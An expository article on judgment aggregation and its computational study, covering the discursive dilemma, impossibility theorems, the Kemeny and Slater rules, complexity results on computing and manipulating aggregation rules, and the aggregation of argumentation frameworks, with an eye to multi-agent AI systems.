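# Computational judgment aggregation and its use in multi-agent AI systems

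## Combining judgments on connected questions: the problem and the main rules

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on several logically connected questions into one set of answers. It belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, whose best-known subject is voting. Judgment aggregation rules take in opinions about what is true instead of the rankings of candidates used by voting rules. Because the questions are connected, deciding each one by simple majority can produce answers that contradict one another, even when every member's own judgments are consistent.

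### From the courtroom to the general problem

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager published the standard example in 1993. Three judges must decide a claim for breach of contract. Legal doctrine makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds both a contract and a breach, and so finds the defendant liable. Another finds a contract but no breach. The third thinks the defendant's conduct would have breached a contract, but that no valid contract existed. If the court votes on liability, the defendant is not liable by two votes to one. If it votes on the two grounds separately, each passes by two to one, and doctrine then makes the defendant liable. Legal scholars call this conflict the doctrinal paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, Poisson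 had pointed out a problem with the same structure in 1837, but the modern literature starts with court decisions.

The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that the problem is not specific to law, and renamed the general version the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002) give a workplace example in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different point, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But every point has a two-to-one majority behind it, so a group that reasons from its majority views would approve the sacrifice.

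### The framework, and an example with seven agents

*Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, 2016) sets out the usual formal vocabulary. The agenda is the set of propositions, with their negations, that the group must judge. A judgment set contains the propositions on the agenda that one agent, or the group, accepts. It is complete if it contains either the proposition or its negation for every question, and consistent if everything in it could be true at once. A profile is the list of all the agents' judgment sets, and an aggregation rule is a function that maps each profile to a collective judgment set, or to several tied ones. The theory usually assumes that each agent's own set is complete and consistent. An odd number of agents prevents ties in simple votes.

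Suppose a panel is judging p, "if p then q", and q. For example, p could be the proposition that greenhouse gas concentrations will exceed a certain level by 2050, and q the proposition that the Arctic Ocean will then be free of ice (Dietrich and List 2026, *Collective intelligence through aggregation*). Seven agents judge as follows.

| | p | if p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | yes | yes | yes |
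| Two agents | yes | no | no |
| Two agents | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes (5–2) | yes (5–2) | no (4–3) |

In the logic that the theory uses, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so all seven agents are consistent. The majority outcome is inconsistent, because p and the conditional together entail q, which the majority rejects. The conditional is itself on the agenda here, so the agents may disagree about the link between p and q as well as about the facts. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) points out that a group could instead impose "if p then q" on everyone as a fixed constraint, and then nobody could accept p while rejecting q.

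Only four of the eight ways to answer this agenda's three yes-or-no questions are consistent: accept everything, accept only p, accept only the conditional, or accept the conditional and q but reject p. A rule that guarantees a complete and consistent answer must return one of these four.

### What each rule does with the seven agents

Under the premise-based rule, the group takes a majority vote on each premise and deduces the conclusion from the results. If p and the conditional are the premises, each passes 5 to 2, so the group accepts q even though four of its seven members reject it. Under the conclusion-based rule, the group votes only on q and rejects it 4 to 3, but has no collective position on the reasons for that verdict.

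The choice of premises can change the outcome. Endriss recommends treating the simple propositions as premises, here p and q, because an answer to every simple proposition settles every compound one. With the same votes, the group then accepts p, rejects q and must therefore reject the conditional, whereas it accepted q when the premises were p and the conditional. Taking p and the conditional as premises has another weakness, which List and Pettit note in general form. If the majority had rejected p and accepted the conditional, those judgments would not have settled q.

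Quota rules accept a proposition when at least a fixed number of agents accept it. Majority voting among seven agents is the quota rule with a threshold of four. A higher threshold can remove the contradiction, and Endriss reports a 2007 result by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that gives the exact level. Let k be the size of the largest set of propositions on the agenda that is contradictory as a whole but becomes consistent once any one member is dropped. With n agents, a uniform quota guarantees consistency if and only if it exceeds (k − 1)/k × n. In the example, that set is p, "if p then q" and "not q", so k is 3 and the quota must exceed 14/3, which means five votes. Five is enough because, if each of the three propositions had five supporters, the seven agents would have made fifteen acceptances in total, more than two each on average, so at least one agent would have accepted all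 three and contradicted itself. With a quota of five, the group accepts p and "if p then q" but has no view on q. This is consistent but rather strange, because q follows obviously from the two propositions the group accepts.

For each consistent judgment set, the Kemeny rule counts the questions on which each agent disagrees with the set, and adds up these counts. It picks the set with the lowest total.

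| Candidate set | Disagreements with the three who accept all | With the two who accept only p | With the two who accept only the conditional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all three | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Accept only p | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Accept only the conditional | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Accept the conditional and q, reject p | 3 | 6 | 2 | 11 |

So the group accepts all three propositions. The inconsistent majority outcome would have scored 7, and the repair that changes the score least is to overturn the narrowest majority, the 4–3 vote against q.

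The Slater rule does not use these margins. It takes the majority judgment on each question and then picks the consistent judgment set closest to that outcome. Three of the four candidates differ from the majority outcome on one question, so they tie and the rule needs a tie-breaker. The Kemeny rule can also produce ties. In the original court case, where every majority is two to one, the three judges' judgment sets tie under it.

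Endriss gives an example of how far the two rules can diverge. The agenda contains six simple propositions and, in two different wordings, the claim that the first is true, or the second and third are both true, or the last three are all true. One judge accepts only the first simple proposition, ten accept only the second and third, and another ten accept only the last three. All 21 accept the compound claim in both wordings. Majorities therefore reject each simple proposition but accept the compound claim, which is a contradiction. The smallest change that removes it is to accept the first proposition, so the Slater rule adopts the lone judge's judgments. The Kemeny rule adopts those of the ten who accept the second and third, which have 53 disagreements with the judges in total, compared with 70 for the lone judge's set.

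According to the Stanford entry, Duddy and Piggins argued in 2012 that counting disagreements question by question counts some of them twice. If two agents both accept q, and one accepts "p and q" while the other does not, their only real dispute is over p, but the count is two. They proposed counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one set into the other. By this measure, accepting only p has a total distance of 5 from the seven agents' judgments and accepting everything has a total of 6, so the group rejects q. A designer who wants the closest consistent set therefore also has to choose a measure of distance, and in this example that choice determines the verdict.

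### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

It would be natural to hope for a better rule that keeps the attractions of majority voting without the contradictions. List and Pettit proved that there is none. They ask three things of a rule:

- *Universal domain*: it works for every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets that also contain whatever follows from them.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which agent holds which judgment set.
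- *Systematicity*: the collective answer on a proposition depends only on the agents' answers to that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

Endriss splits systematicity into two parts: independence (the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition) and neutrality (the same pattern of votes has the same effect on every proposition). The theorem is that no rule with these two properties and anonymity (all voters are treated alike) always produces complete, consistent and deductively closed collective judgment sets on an agenda containing p, q and "p and q". Deductively closed means that the group accepts whatever its accepted propositions entail.

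Endriss gives a short proof, which can be illustrated with seven agents. Suppose three agents accept both p and q, one accepts only p, one accepts only q, and two accept neither. Then four agents accept p, four accept q, and four accept "not both". By anonymity only the number of supporters matters, and by systematicity propositions with equal numbers of supporters must be treated alike, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "not p", "not q" and "p and q", which is also a contradiction. The same construction works for any odd number of agents that is three or more, and with an even number ties lead to a contradiction sooner.

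The argument also applies to the agenda with the conditional. Suppose that, of seven agents, one accepts all three propositions, three accept only p, one accepts only "if p then q", and two accept the conditional and q but reject p. Then p, the conditional and "not q" have four supporters each, and the same contradiction follows. The proof doesn't assume majority voting, so it applies equally to two-thirds rules, unanimity rules and rules that nobody has proposed. Changing the threshold therefore can't solve the problem unless the group gives up at least one of the proof's conditions.

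Each rule above gives up something different.

| Rule | Verdict on q with the seven agents | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Majority on every proposition | rejects q, against its own premises | consistency |
| Premise-based (premises p and the conditional) | accepts q | systematicity |
| Conclusion-based | rejects q | completeness, and equal treatment of propositions |
| Quota of five | none | completeness and deductive closure |
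| Kemeny | accepts q | independence, and so systematicity |
| Slater | three-way tie | independence, and so systematicity |

A small change to the profile shows the loss of independence. Suppose the two agents who accept only the conditional switch to accepting only p. The votes on q stay the same, with three for and four against. But the conditional now loses 4 to 3, and both the premise-based rule and the Kemeny rule switch from accepting q to rejecting it.

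There are two further ways out. A dictatorship, which copies one agent's judgment set whatever the others think, gives up only anonymity. A group can also give up universal domain if it has grounds to expect well-behaved profiles. List had shown that majority voting is consistent whenever the agents can be lined up so that, for each proposition, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. The group then adopts the judgment set of the agent in the middle. The seven agents cannot be lined up this way. The three who accept q would have to be at one end, and any order of the other four would then place an opponent of p between its supporters or an opponent of the conditional between its supporters.

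Most of the practical rules give up independence, because if q follows from other propositions the group has voted on, it seems odd to forbid the group from considering those votes when it decides on q. Several theorists have attacked the condition on this ground. Its defenders value it mainly as a means of protecting a rule against agents who misreport their judgments on one question to sway the result on another.

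The theory, which began with court decisions, also applies to voting. Endriss shows how to encode a ranking of candidates as a judgment set over propositions such as "a is better than b", together with propositions stating that preferences are transitive. Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, is then another example of an inconsistent majority outcome. Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting follows from results on judgment aggregation.

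### Questions with many possible answers

Many panels estimate quantities instead of answering yes or no. Dietrich and List extend the theory to such cases. In their opening example, three experts forecast an economy's productivity per worker, number of workers and GDP, and all agree that GDP is the product of the other two.

| | Productivity (euros per worker) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
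| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert's GDP estimate equals their productivity estimate multiplied by their workforce estimate, but this is not true of the medians or the averages. The median productivity and workforce imply a GDP of 2,756 billion, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. The average productivity and workforce imply 3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is 3,016 billion. Averaging numerical estimates can therefore produce the same kind of inconsistency as yes-or-no votes.

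Their first theorem shows how widely the trouble spreads. It concerns problems in which at least three variables constrain one another jointly, so that some combination of three or more values is impossible although each smaller part of it is possible. For any such problem, no rule satisfies all six of these conditions:

- *Universality*: every profile of consistent estimates is admissible.
- *Collective rationality*: the collective estimates respect the constraints.
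- *Anonymity*: all evaluators count equally.
- *Pairwise neutrality*: if the group splits into two camps, each united behind one set of estimates, the camp that wins would also win if the camps swapped positions.
- *Issuewise independence*: the collective value of a variable depends only on the individual estimates of that variable.
- *Reinforcement monotonicity*: if one more evaluator comes round to the collective estimates, those estimates do not change.

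The median fails only collective rationality. Averaging fails both collective rationality and reinforcement monotonicity. For example, if half the panel says 10 and half says 20, the average is 15. If someone who said 10 then switches to 15, the average rises, even though that person has moved to agree with it.

Dietrich and List call those last two conditions contestable, but their second theorem gives a reason to care about them. An evaluator can manipulate a rule if misreporting lets it pull the collective value of some variable towards its own sincere estimate. Averaging can be manipulated in this way, since a panel member who finds the average too low can raise it by reporting an exaggerated figure. The second theorem shows that any universal rule immune to manipulation must satisfy both issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Someone can sometimes shift a variable by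 misreporting a different one if independence fails, or by misreporting the variable itself if monotonicity fails. The third theorem follows from the first two: for problems of this kind, no rule immune to manipulation can also satisfy universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality. If a panel insists on coherent figures and equal treatment, its members will sometimes be able to gain by misreporting. Whether they do so depends on what they know about the others and how much they value honesty.

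Dietrich and List still favour the median overall, partly because it is accurate when evaluators tend to be competent, and suggest a premise-based version where coherence matters. In that version, the panel multiplies its median productivity by its median workforce, which gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. The result again depends on the choice of premises. A panel that took workforce and GDP as basic would keep the median GDP of 2,900 billion and derive a productivity of about 111,500 euros instead of 106,000. This dependence does little harm where some variables clearly determine the others, but in a system such as the climate, where many variables affect one another, there may be no principled way to choose the premises.

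### How artificial intelligence took up the subject

In LMU's *How groups make good decisions* (2026), List says this work could be useful in AI systems where several agents pool information. Computer scientists had reached the same problem independently, well before philosophers named it. Belief merging, which dates from the early 1990s, aims to combine several databases or expert opinions, each a set of logical formulas, into one consistent whole.

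An early method pooled all the experts' formulas and kept a maximal consistent subset. The Stanford entry shows its weakness with an example of four medical experts. Two hold that vaccines A and B work in older people. One holds that D works and A does not. The fourth holds that A works and that if B works, so does C. Pooling leaves two maximal consistent subsets, one with A and one without. The method cannot choose between them because it does not record that three of the four experts endorsed A.

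Later methods took into account how many sources held each view. In the framework that Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez developed from 1998, a merging operator selects the outcomes closest to the sources from those that satisfy a stated constraint. One family of operators minimises total dissatisfaction, and another spreads it evenly. If two friends want to give a colleague both a book and a dinner, and a third wants to give neither, the first family selects both presents and the second selects just one. Gabriella Pigozzi brought these operators into judgment aggregation in 2006, where minimising the summed distance is the same idea as the Kemeny rule. Belief merging still allows a wider range of inputs than judgment aggregation, since sources need not address the same questions and may violate the constraint that the merged result must satisfy.

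Daniele Porello and Ulle Endriss applied the theory to ontologies, the formal vocabularies that tell software how the concepts in a domain relate to one another. Different experts may build incompatible ontologies, and merging them is an aggregation problem. The journal version of this work appeared in 2014, according to Endriss's *Publications* list. Collective annotation is closer to everyday machine learning. Researchers in computational linguistics need labeled texts and often pay many non-experts online to label them. In 2013, Endriss and Raquel Fernández treated combining those labels as a problem for social choice theory. Two further papers in 2014 studied methods for doing so, one through axioms and one empirically. Endriss acknowledged in 2016 that nobody had yet developed any of these applications in depth.

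Slavkovik suggested that software agents might need such rules more than people do. Outside the courts, people tend to avoid formally aggregating complex judgments and instead talk until they reach some consensus, which artificial agents could not do in 2016. Language models can, so this part of the case for formal rules is now weaker.

By 2014 enough computer scientists were working on judgment aggregation to hold a meeting of their own. Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science research, held seminar 14202 from 12 to 15 May that year (Dagstuhl, *JA4AI*, 2014). According to the seminar's report, *Judgment Aggregation for Artificial Intelligence*, philosophy, political science and law had dominated the subject until recently, and researchers still published within their separate disciplines.

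The first comprehensive textbook, *Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2014), came out in the same year and was written mainly for graduate students and researchers in computer science and AI. *Judgment Aggregation* is organised around the impossibility results. After a history and the basic definitions, it examines which coalitions of agents can get a proposition accepted, and uses this to prove that reasonable-looking conditions lead to dictatorship. It then groups the escape routes by the condition each relaxes. Restricting the profiles relaxes universal domain, abstention and quota rules relax the requirements on the output, and premise-based and distance-based rules relax independence. The next chapter covers manipulation, and the one after it classifies rules by whether they use the majority outcome alone, the outcome with its margins, or changes to the individual judgments.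 The last chapter covers deliberation, in which agents revise their judgments in response to one another before any vote, and includes a separate impossibility theorem.

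## What proofs show about computing, checking and manipulating the rules

A system can use an aggregation rule only if it can work out the result in reasonable time. In *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012) began the systematic study of how long that takes. They also asked how hard it is for an agent to find a lie that gets it a result it prefers, and how hard it is to check in advance that an agenda cannot produce contradictions.

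Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. A problem is in P if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length. A rule whose outcome can be computed in polynomial time usually stays usable as the agenda grows. For problems in NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but may have no quick way to find one. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast algorithm for any of them would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and most researchers believe that none exists. Problems complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy are probably hard even for a computer that gets instant answers to NP questions, typically because they ask whether one choice works against every possible reply. A rule in these harder categories will probably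 take impractically long on some large inputs.

### Computing the outcome

Quota rules are in P, because the computer only has to count. With seven agents and 100 questions, it counts 700 votes.

The premise-based rule is also in P if the agenda contains every simple proposition that appears in its compound ones, and the premises are exactly the simple propositions and their negations. Majority votes then give each simple proposition a truth value, and the computer uses these values to evaluate the compound ones. Without these assumptions, the majorities on the premises might contradict one another or leave a conclusion undecided.

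The premise-based rule is fast to compute, but it can reject a conclusion that every agent accepts. Suppose three agents judge p, q, r and "p or q or r", and each accepts a different one of the three simple propositions. All three agents then accept the disjunction. But each simple proposition loses 2 to 1, so the rule rejects the disjunction.

Computing the Kemeny rule means finding the best of all the consistent judgment sets. If the simple propositions can be true or false in any combination, each additional simple proposition doubles the number of sets.

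| Simple propositions | Candidate judgment sets | Time at a billion candidates per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about a microsecond |
| 20 | about 1 million | about a millisecond |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 13 days |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years |

A problem with many candidates can still be easy if there is a shortcut. When the questions have no logical connection, for example, the majority outcome is always consistent and the Kemeny rule returns it. Endriss, Grandi and Porello used a reduction to show that a general shortcut is unlikely. A reduction translates every instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one, so a fast method for the new problem would also solve the old one.

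They started from the Kemeny rule for elections, which looks for the ranking of the candidates that disagrees least with the voters' rankings. As in the encoding of Condorcet's paradox, the agenda contains propositions that rank one candidate above another and formulas that make rankings coherent. With m candidates, they included each of these formulas m² + 1 times in slightly different wordings. Every voter accepts all the copies, so a collective judgment set that violated a formula would lose more agreement with the voters on the copies than it could gain elsewhere. The best judgment set therefore encodes a best ranking. Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel had already shown in 2005 how hard it is to decide whether a given candidate comes first in such a ranking.

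The exact class is Θ₂ᵖ, which lies just above NP. It contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could also ask an oracle NP questions, with the number of questions growing at most logarithmically with the input's size. For the Kemeny rule, the basic NP question is whether some consistent judgment set has at most K disagreements with the agents. With 100 propositions and seven agents, the lowest total number of disagreements is between 0 and 700, so repeatedly halving the range finds it with about ten NP questions. One more determines whether a consistent set with that total accepts a given proposition. The Kemeny rule is Θ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is in this class and as hard as any problem in it.

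*The Complexity Landscape of Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, de Haan and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to eleven rules that work on any agenda and always give consistent outcomes. Its results involve three more complexity classes. Δ₂ᵖ allows polynomially many NP questions, Σ₂ᵖ is at the full second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and Θ₃ᵖ is like Θ₂ᵖ except that the questions to the oracle may be Σ₂ᵖ problems.

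| Rule | What it picks | Complete for |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | fewest total disagreements with the agents | Θ₂ᵖ |
| Slater | closest to the majority outcome | Θ₂ᵖ |
| MaxHamming | smallest disagreement with the worst-off agent | Θ₂ᵖ |
| Young | a majority outcome made consistent by removing the fewest agents | Θ₂ᵖ |
| Dodgson | a majority outcome made consistent by changing the fewest individual judgments | Θ₂ᵖ |
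| Reversal-scoring | highest score, where a judgment counts for more if an agent would have to change more answers to drop it | Θ₂ᵖ |
| LexiMax | as many as possible of the strongest majorities, then of the next strongest, and so on | Δ₂ᵖ |
| Condorcet | majority judgments, kept until no more fit consistently | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Ranked-agenda | majority judgments in order of strength, skipping any that would cause a contradiction | Σ₂ᵖ |
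| AvgGeo | smallest total distance, counted in coherent changes | Θ₃ᵖ |
| MaxGeo | smallest distance from the worst-off agent, counted in coherent changes | Θ₃ᵖ |

The last two rules use the distance that Duddy and Piggins proposed to avoid counting one dispute twice. Using this distance raises the problem's complexity by one level. The *Errata* to the survey restore a missing superscript in five problem definitions and change none of these results.

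The Kemeny, Slater and reversal-scoring rules are all Θ₂ᵖ-complete but can give different answers, so a designer cannot use complexity to choose between them. In the survey's running example, a machine with four components is broken, and the technicians know that component 1 is faulty, or component 3 is, or components 2 and 4 both are. Of the eleven technicians, three blame only component 1, three blame only component 3, one blames 3 and 4, and four blame 2 and 4. For each component, a majority says that it works, but these majorities cannot all be right because the machine is broken. The Kemeny rule selects component 3 alone, with 19 disagreements against 20 for the next best diagnosis. The Slater rule gives a tie between component 1 alone and component 3 alone. The reversal-scoring rule selects 2, 3 and 4 together, which no technician proposed.

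### Finding a profitable lie

To study manipulation, Endriss, Grandi and Porello assumed that each agent wants the collective judgment set to differ from its own on as few questions as possible. Under a quota rule, such an agent never gains by lying, because its vote on a question affects only that question. Under the premise-based rule, a vote on one question can also change the result on another, so an agent can gain by lying.

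Suppose three agents judge p, q and "p or q", with p and q as the premises.

| | p | q | p or q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | no | no | no |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Premise-based outcome | no | no | no |
| Outcome if agent 3 falsely accepts p | yes | no | yes |

Agent 3 believes "p or q" because it believes q, but no other agent does. If it claims to accept p as well, p gains a majority and the group accepts "p or q". The honest outcome differs from agent 3's true judgments on q and "p or q", and the dishonest one differs on p and q. Both outcomes therefore differ on two propositions, so the lie helps only if agent 3 cares most about the conclusion, "p or q". If the agenda contained "p or q" in two wordings, lying would reduce the number of differences from three to two, and would help even if agent 3 gave every proposition equal weight.

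The proof that manipulation is hard uses this trick in a reduction from SAT, the best-known NP-complete problem. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Given any formula F with variables p₁ to pₘ, the reduction adds two new propositions, q₁ and q₂. The agenda contains p₁ to pₘ, q₁, q₂ and m + 2 wordings of the conclusion "q₁, or both F and q₂". Three agents vote as follows.

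| | p₁ to pₘ | q₁ | q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | all yes | no | no |
| Agent 2 | all no | no | yes |
| Agent 3 | all yes | yes | no |

Agents 1 and 2 both reject q₁, so it fails whatever agent 3 does. They disagree on every other simple proposition, so agent 3 decides those. If agent 3 is honest, q₁ and q₂ both fail, and so does the conclusion, which agent 3 accepts. The outcome then differs from its judgments on m + 3 propositions: q₁ and all m + 2 copies of the conclusion. Agent 3 can do better only by accepting q₂ and voting on p₁ to pₘ in a way that makes F true. The outcome then matches its judgment on every copy of the conclusion and differs on at most m + 2 simple propositions. A lie that helps agent 3 therefore exists exactly when F has a solution. Since a computer can quickly check whether a proposed lie works, manipulating the premise-based rule is NP-complete.

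Endriss, Grandi and Porello left the question open for the Kemeny rule, because even computing the honest outcome is hard. *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation* (Conati, Niskanen and colleagues, 2024) proved that manipulation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under the Slater, MaxHamming, Young and Dodgson rules, as earlier work had shown for Kemeny. The manipulator here instead wants particular propositions to appear in every winning judgment set, and the problem is just as hard if it wants only one. Bribery, in which an outsider changes the reports of a limited number of agents, is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete under all five rules.

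On standard assumptions, these theorems rule out a program that quickly decides for every agenda and profile whether a lie would succeed. They don't show that successful lies are rare, or that an agent would struggle to find one in an ordinary case. Agent 3, for example, can see without an algorithm how accepting p would affect "p or q". Endriss, Grandi and Porello themselves cite research on voting that strongly suggests NP-hardness gives little protection in practice. The theorems also assume that the manipulator knows how everyone else will vote. Hiding agents' judgments from one another until all have reported may therefore be a better defence than choosing a rule that is NP-hard to manipulate.

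### Checking an agenda in advance

Majority voting is fast and gives agents no reason to lie about their judgments, but it is safe only for some agendas. An agenda is safe for a rule if consistent individual judgments can never lead to an inconsistent outcome. It is safe for majority voting exactly when every inconsistent set of propositions from the agenda contains an inconsistent pair or a single self-contradictory proposition. Nehring and Puppe discovered this result and called the condition the median property.

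Two propositions that each win a majority cannot contradict each other, because any two majorities overlap and so at least one agent accepts both. Three majorities need not share a member, which is why the agenda with p, q and "p and q" fails the test. The propositions p, q and "not both" are jointly inconsistent, but any two of them can be true together, and in the original court case all three won majorities.

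Removing q as a separate question makes the agenda safe for majority voting, because any contradictory set drawn from p, "p and q" and their negations contains two propositions that contradict each other. But the agenda still isn't safe for every reasonable-looking rule. For example, a rule that accepts a proposition when an odd number of agents do treats all agents alike and all propositions alike. Suppose one of three agents accepts p and "p and q", another accepts p but not "p and q", and the third rejects both. Exactly one agent accepts "p and q" and exactly one accepts "not p", so the group accepts both, even though they contradict each other.

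Endriss, Grandi and Porello worked out when an agenda is safe for a whole class of rules, which matters if a designer knows only some properties of the rule the agents will use. If the rules must be anonymous, complete and neutral (treating propositions with the same supporters alike), every inconsistent set of propositions on the agenda must contain either a self-contradictory proposition or a pair in which one is equivalent to the negation of the other. If the rules are independent but need not be neutral, even two wordings of the same question can get inconsistent answers, because a rule may apply different thresholds to them. A guarantee this broad is available only for agendas whose questions have almost no logical connection, and such agendas hardly need judgment aggregation.

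Checking any of these conditions is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which puts it at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Problems in Π₂ᵖ are the complements of those in Σ₂ᵖ and involve deciding whether every choice has a suitable reply. Here, the choice is an inconsistent set of propositions, and the reply is an inconsistent pair or single member of that set. For a set of ten propositions, a program would need one consistency test for the whole set and up to 55 for its members and pairs. Each test is an instance of SAT, and the number of sets to examine grows exponentially with the size of the agenda. However, a designer who uses the same agenda many times needs to check it only once, and a standing panel with a handful of questions could easily check every set.

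### Easier agendas and practical solvers

All these hardness results allow the agenda to contain arbitrary logical formulas. *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (de Haan, 2018) argued that this makes them too pessimistic, and examined cases where the links between questions have a simpler form. In this set-up, the agents vote on simple issues, and a separate constraint determines which combinations of answers are possible.

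One simple form of constraint, the Krom formula, lists conditions that each mention at most two issues. For example, "if we use software tool 1 or tool 2, we must buy the package" splits into one condition for each tool. The majority outcome always satisfies such constraints, again because any two majorities share a voter. Rules that return the majority outcome whenever it is consistent, including Kemeny and Slater, can therefore be computed in polynomial time under these constraints.

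Definite Horn formulas are slightly more expressive. They allow conditions in which several issues together imply one more, such as "if we hire both researchers, we must rent another office". The Kemeny and Slater rules remain Θ₂ᵖ-hard with these constraints. The legal rule in the contract case, which started the field, has this form, since a contract and a breach together imply liability, and liability implies each of them. Constraints of this kind are therefore enough to make the Kemeny rule hard on large agendas.

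The ranked-agenda rule is easier to compute. With a fixed order for breaking ties, it goes down the list of judgments and checks whether each one is consistent with those already accepted. For both Krom and Horn constraints, each check takes polynomial time, so the whole rule does too. MaxHamming is hard to compute even without constraints, because finding an outcome close to every agent's judgments is difficult in itself. De Haan also obtained positive results for constraints written as a certain kind of Boolean circuit, in which the parts joined by "and" share no variables, and applied them to votes on how to spend a budget.

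A group that cannot simplify its agenda can use a general-purpose solver. Maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT, is an optimisation version of SAT. Given hard conditions and weighted soft conditions, a MaxSAT solver looks for an assignment that meets every hard condition and minimises the total weight of the soft conditions it breaks. The Kemeny rule fits this form exactly, with the logical links as hard conditions and each possible judgment as a soft condition weighted by the number of agents who hold it.

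For example, given the seven agents' votes on p, "if p then q" and q, accepting all three propositions breaks the soft conditions for their negations. The weights of those conditions add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, the same total as in the Kemeny count.

Answer-set programming is another option. The user describes the admissible solutions in a logical language, and a solver searches for them. Endriss, de Haan and colleagues note that its standard form with optimisation can express the Θ₂ᵖ-complete rules, but the Θ₃ᵖ-complete ones need a stronger version. *SAT-based Judgment Aggregation* (Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo, 2023) instead presents algorithms built on SAT and MaxSAT solvers. The Guide to Experiments in COMSOC, a catalogue of experiments in computational social choice, lists tests of their Kemeny and Slater methods on random elections with 1,000 voters and 5 to 100 candidates, which means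 up to 4,950 pairwise comparisons. These are the sizes they tried, and the solver may not have finished on all of them. A later paper by the same researchers, *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, covered nine rules and used real preference data. Its methods scaled well beyond the answer-set approach for all nine.

Manipulators can use solvers too. The algorithm of Conati, Niskanen and colleagues first uses a MaxSAT solver to find a false report that could produce the desired outcome. It then checks whether the same report could equally well produce an outcome without the desired propositions. If it could not, the manipulation succeeds. Otherwise, the algorithm rules out that report and others that would fail for the same reason, then searches again. In tests on standard preference data, the algorithm solved more cases when it ruled out many reports at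 a time than when it ruled them out one by one.

Worst-case proofs describe how the work can grow with the size of the problem, but they do not show that small agendas are slow in practice. If seven AI agents answer ten simple yes-or-no questions, there are at most 1,024 candidate judgment sets. A program can find the Kemeny outcome by checking every one, which takes about 72,000 comparisons of single answers. An agent that knew the others' judgments could also test every possible false report with some 73 million comparisons. An ordinary computer can do that in about a second. At this size, the Kemeny rule is therefore practical to use, and its complexity does not protect it from manipulation.

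## What proofs and tests show about combining arguments

The rules discussed so far combine judgments on propositions. Debaters also disagree about arguments, for example about whether one argument undermines another, and computer scientists have adapted judgment aggregation to these disagreements. They mostly use the argumentation framework, a model Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It is a directed graph whose nodes are arguments and whose arrows show which argument attacks which. The model leaves out the arguments' content, so the attacks alone determine which arguments a reasonable agent can accept.

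Suppose argument A attacks argument B, and B attacks argument C. Nothing attacks A, so an agent should accept it and reject B. B is C's only attacker, so A defends C, and the agent can accept C too. An extension is a set of arguments that an agent can accept together under a stated criterion. The most cautious of the usual criteria gives the grounded extension. An agent finds it by accepting every argument that has no attackers, then every argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments already accepted, and repeating the second step until nothing changes. A stable extension is a set whose members do not attack one another and in which at least one member attacks each argument outside the set. In the example, both criteria select A and C.

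The two criteria agree on every graph without cycles, but they can differ when arguments attack each other. Pigozzi's *Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation* uses the example of two arguments about Richard Nixon: he is a Quaker, so he is a pacifist; and he is a Republican, so he is not a pacifist. The grounded extension is empty because each argument attacks the other and nothing else defends either one. But each argument on its own is a stable extension.

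### When the majority's graph is a cycle

Suppose three agents consider the same three arguments but disagree about the attacks.

| | A attacks B | B attacks C | C attacks A | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | no | A and C |
| Agent 2 | no | yes | yes | A and B |
| Agent 3 | yes | no | yes | B and C |
| Majority | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | none |

Each agent's graph is a chain with a clear result, but the majority's graph is a cycle. Its grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker. It has no stable extension either, because any two of the arguments conflict and none attacks both of the others. As in the discursive dilemma, coherent individual views produce an incoherent majority view. Voting on the arguments instead of the attacks doesn't help. Each argument has two agents who accept it, so the group would accept all three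 even though majorities think they attack one another.

Requiring unanimity for each attack would leave no attacks, and the group would again accept all three arguments, though no agent does. A distance-based rule like Kemeny's would select the cycle-free graph with the fewest disagreements. The three agents' own graphs tie, with four disagreements each.

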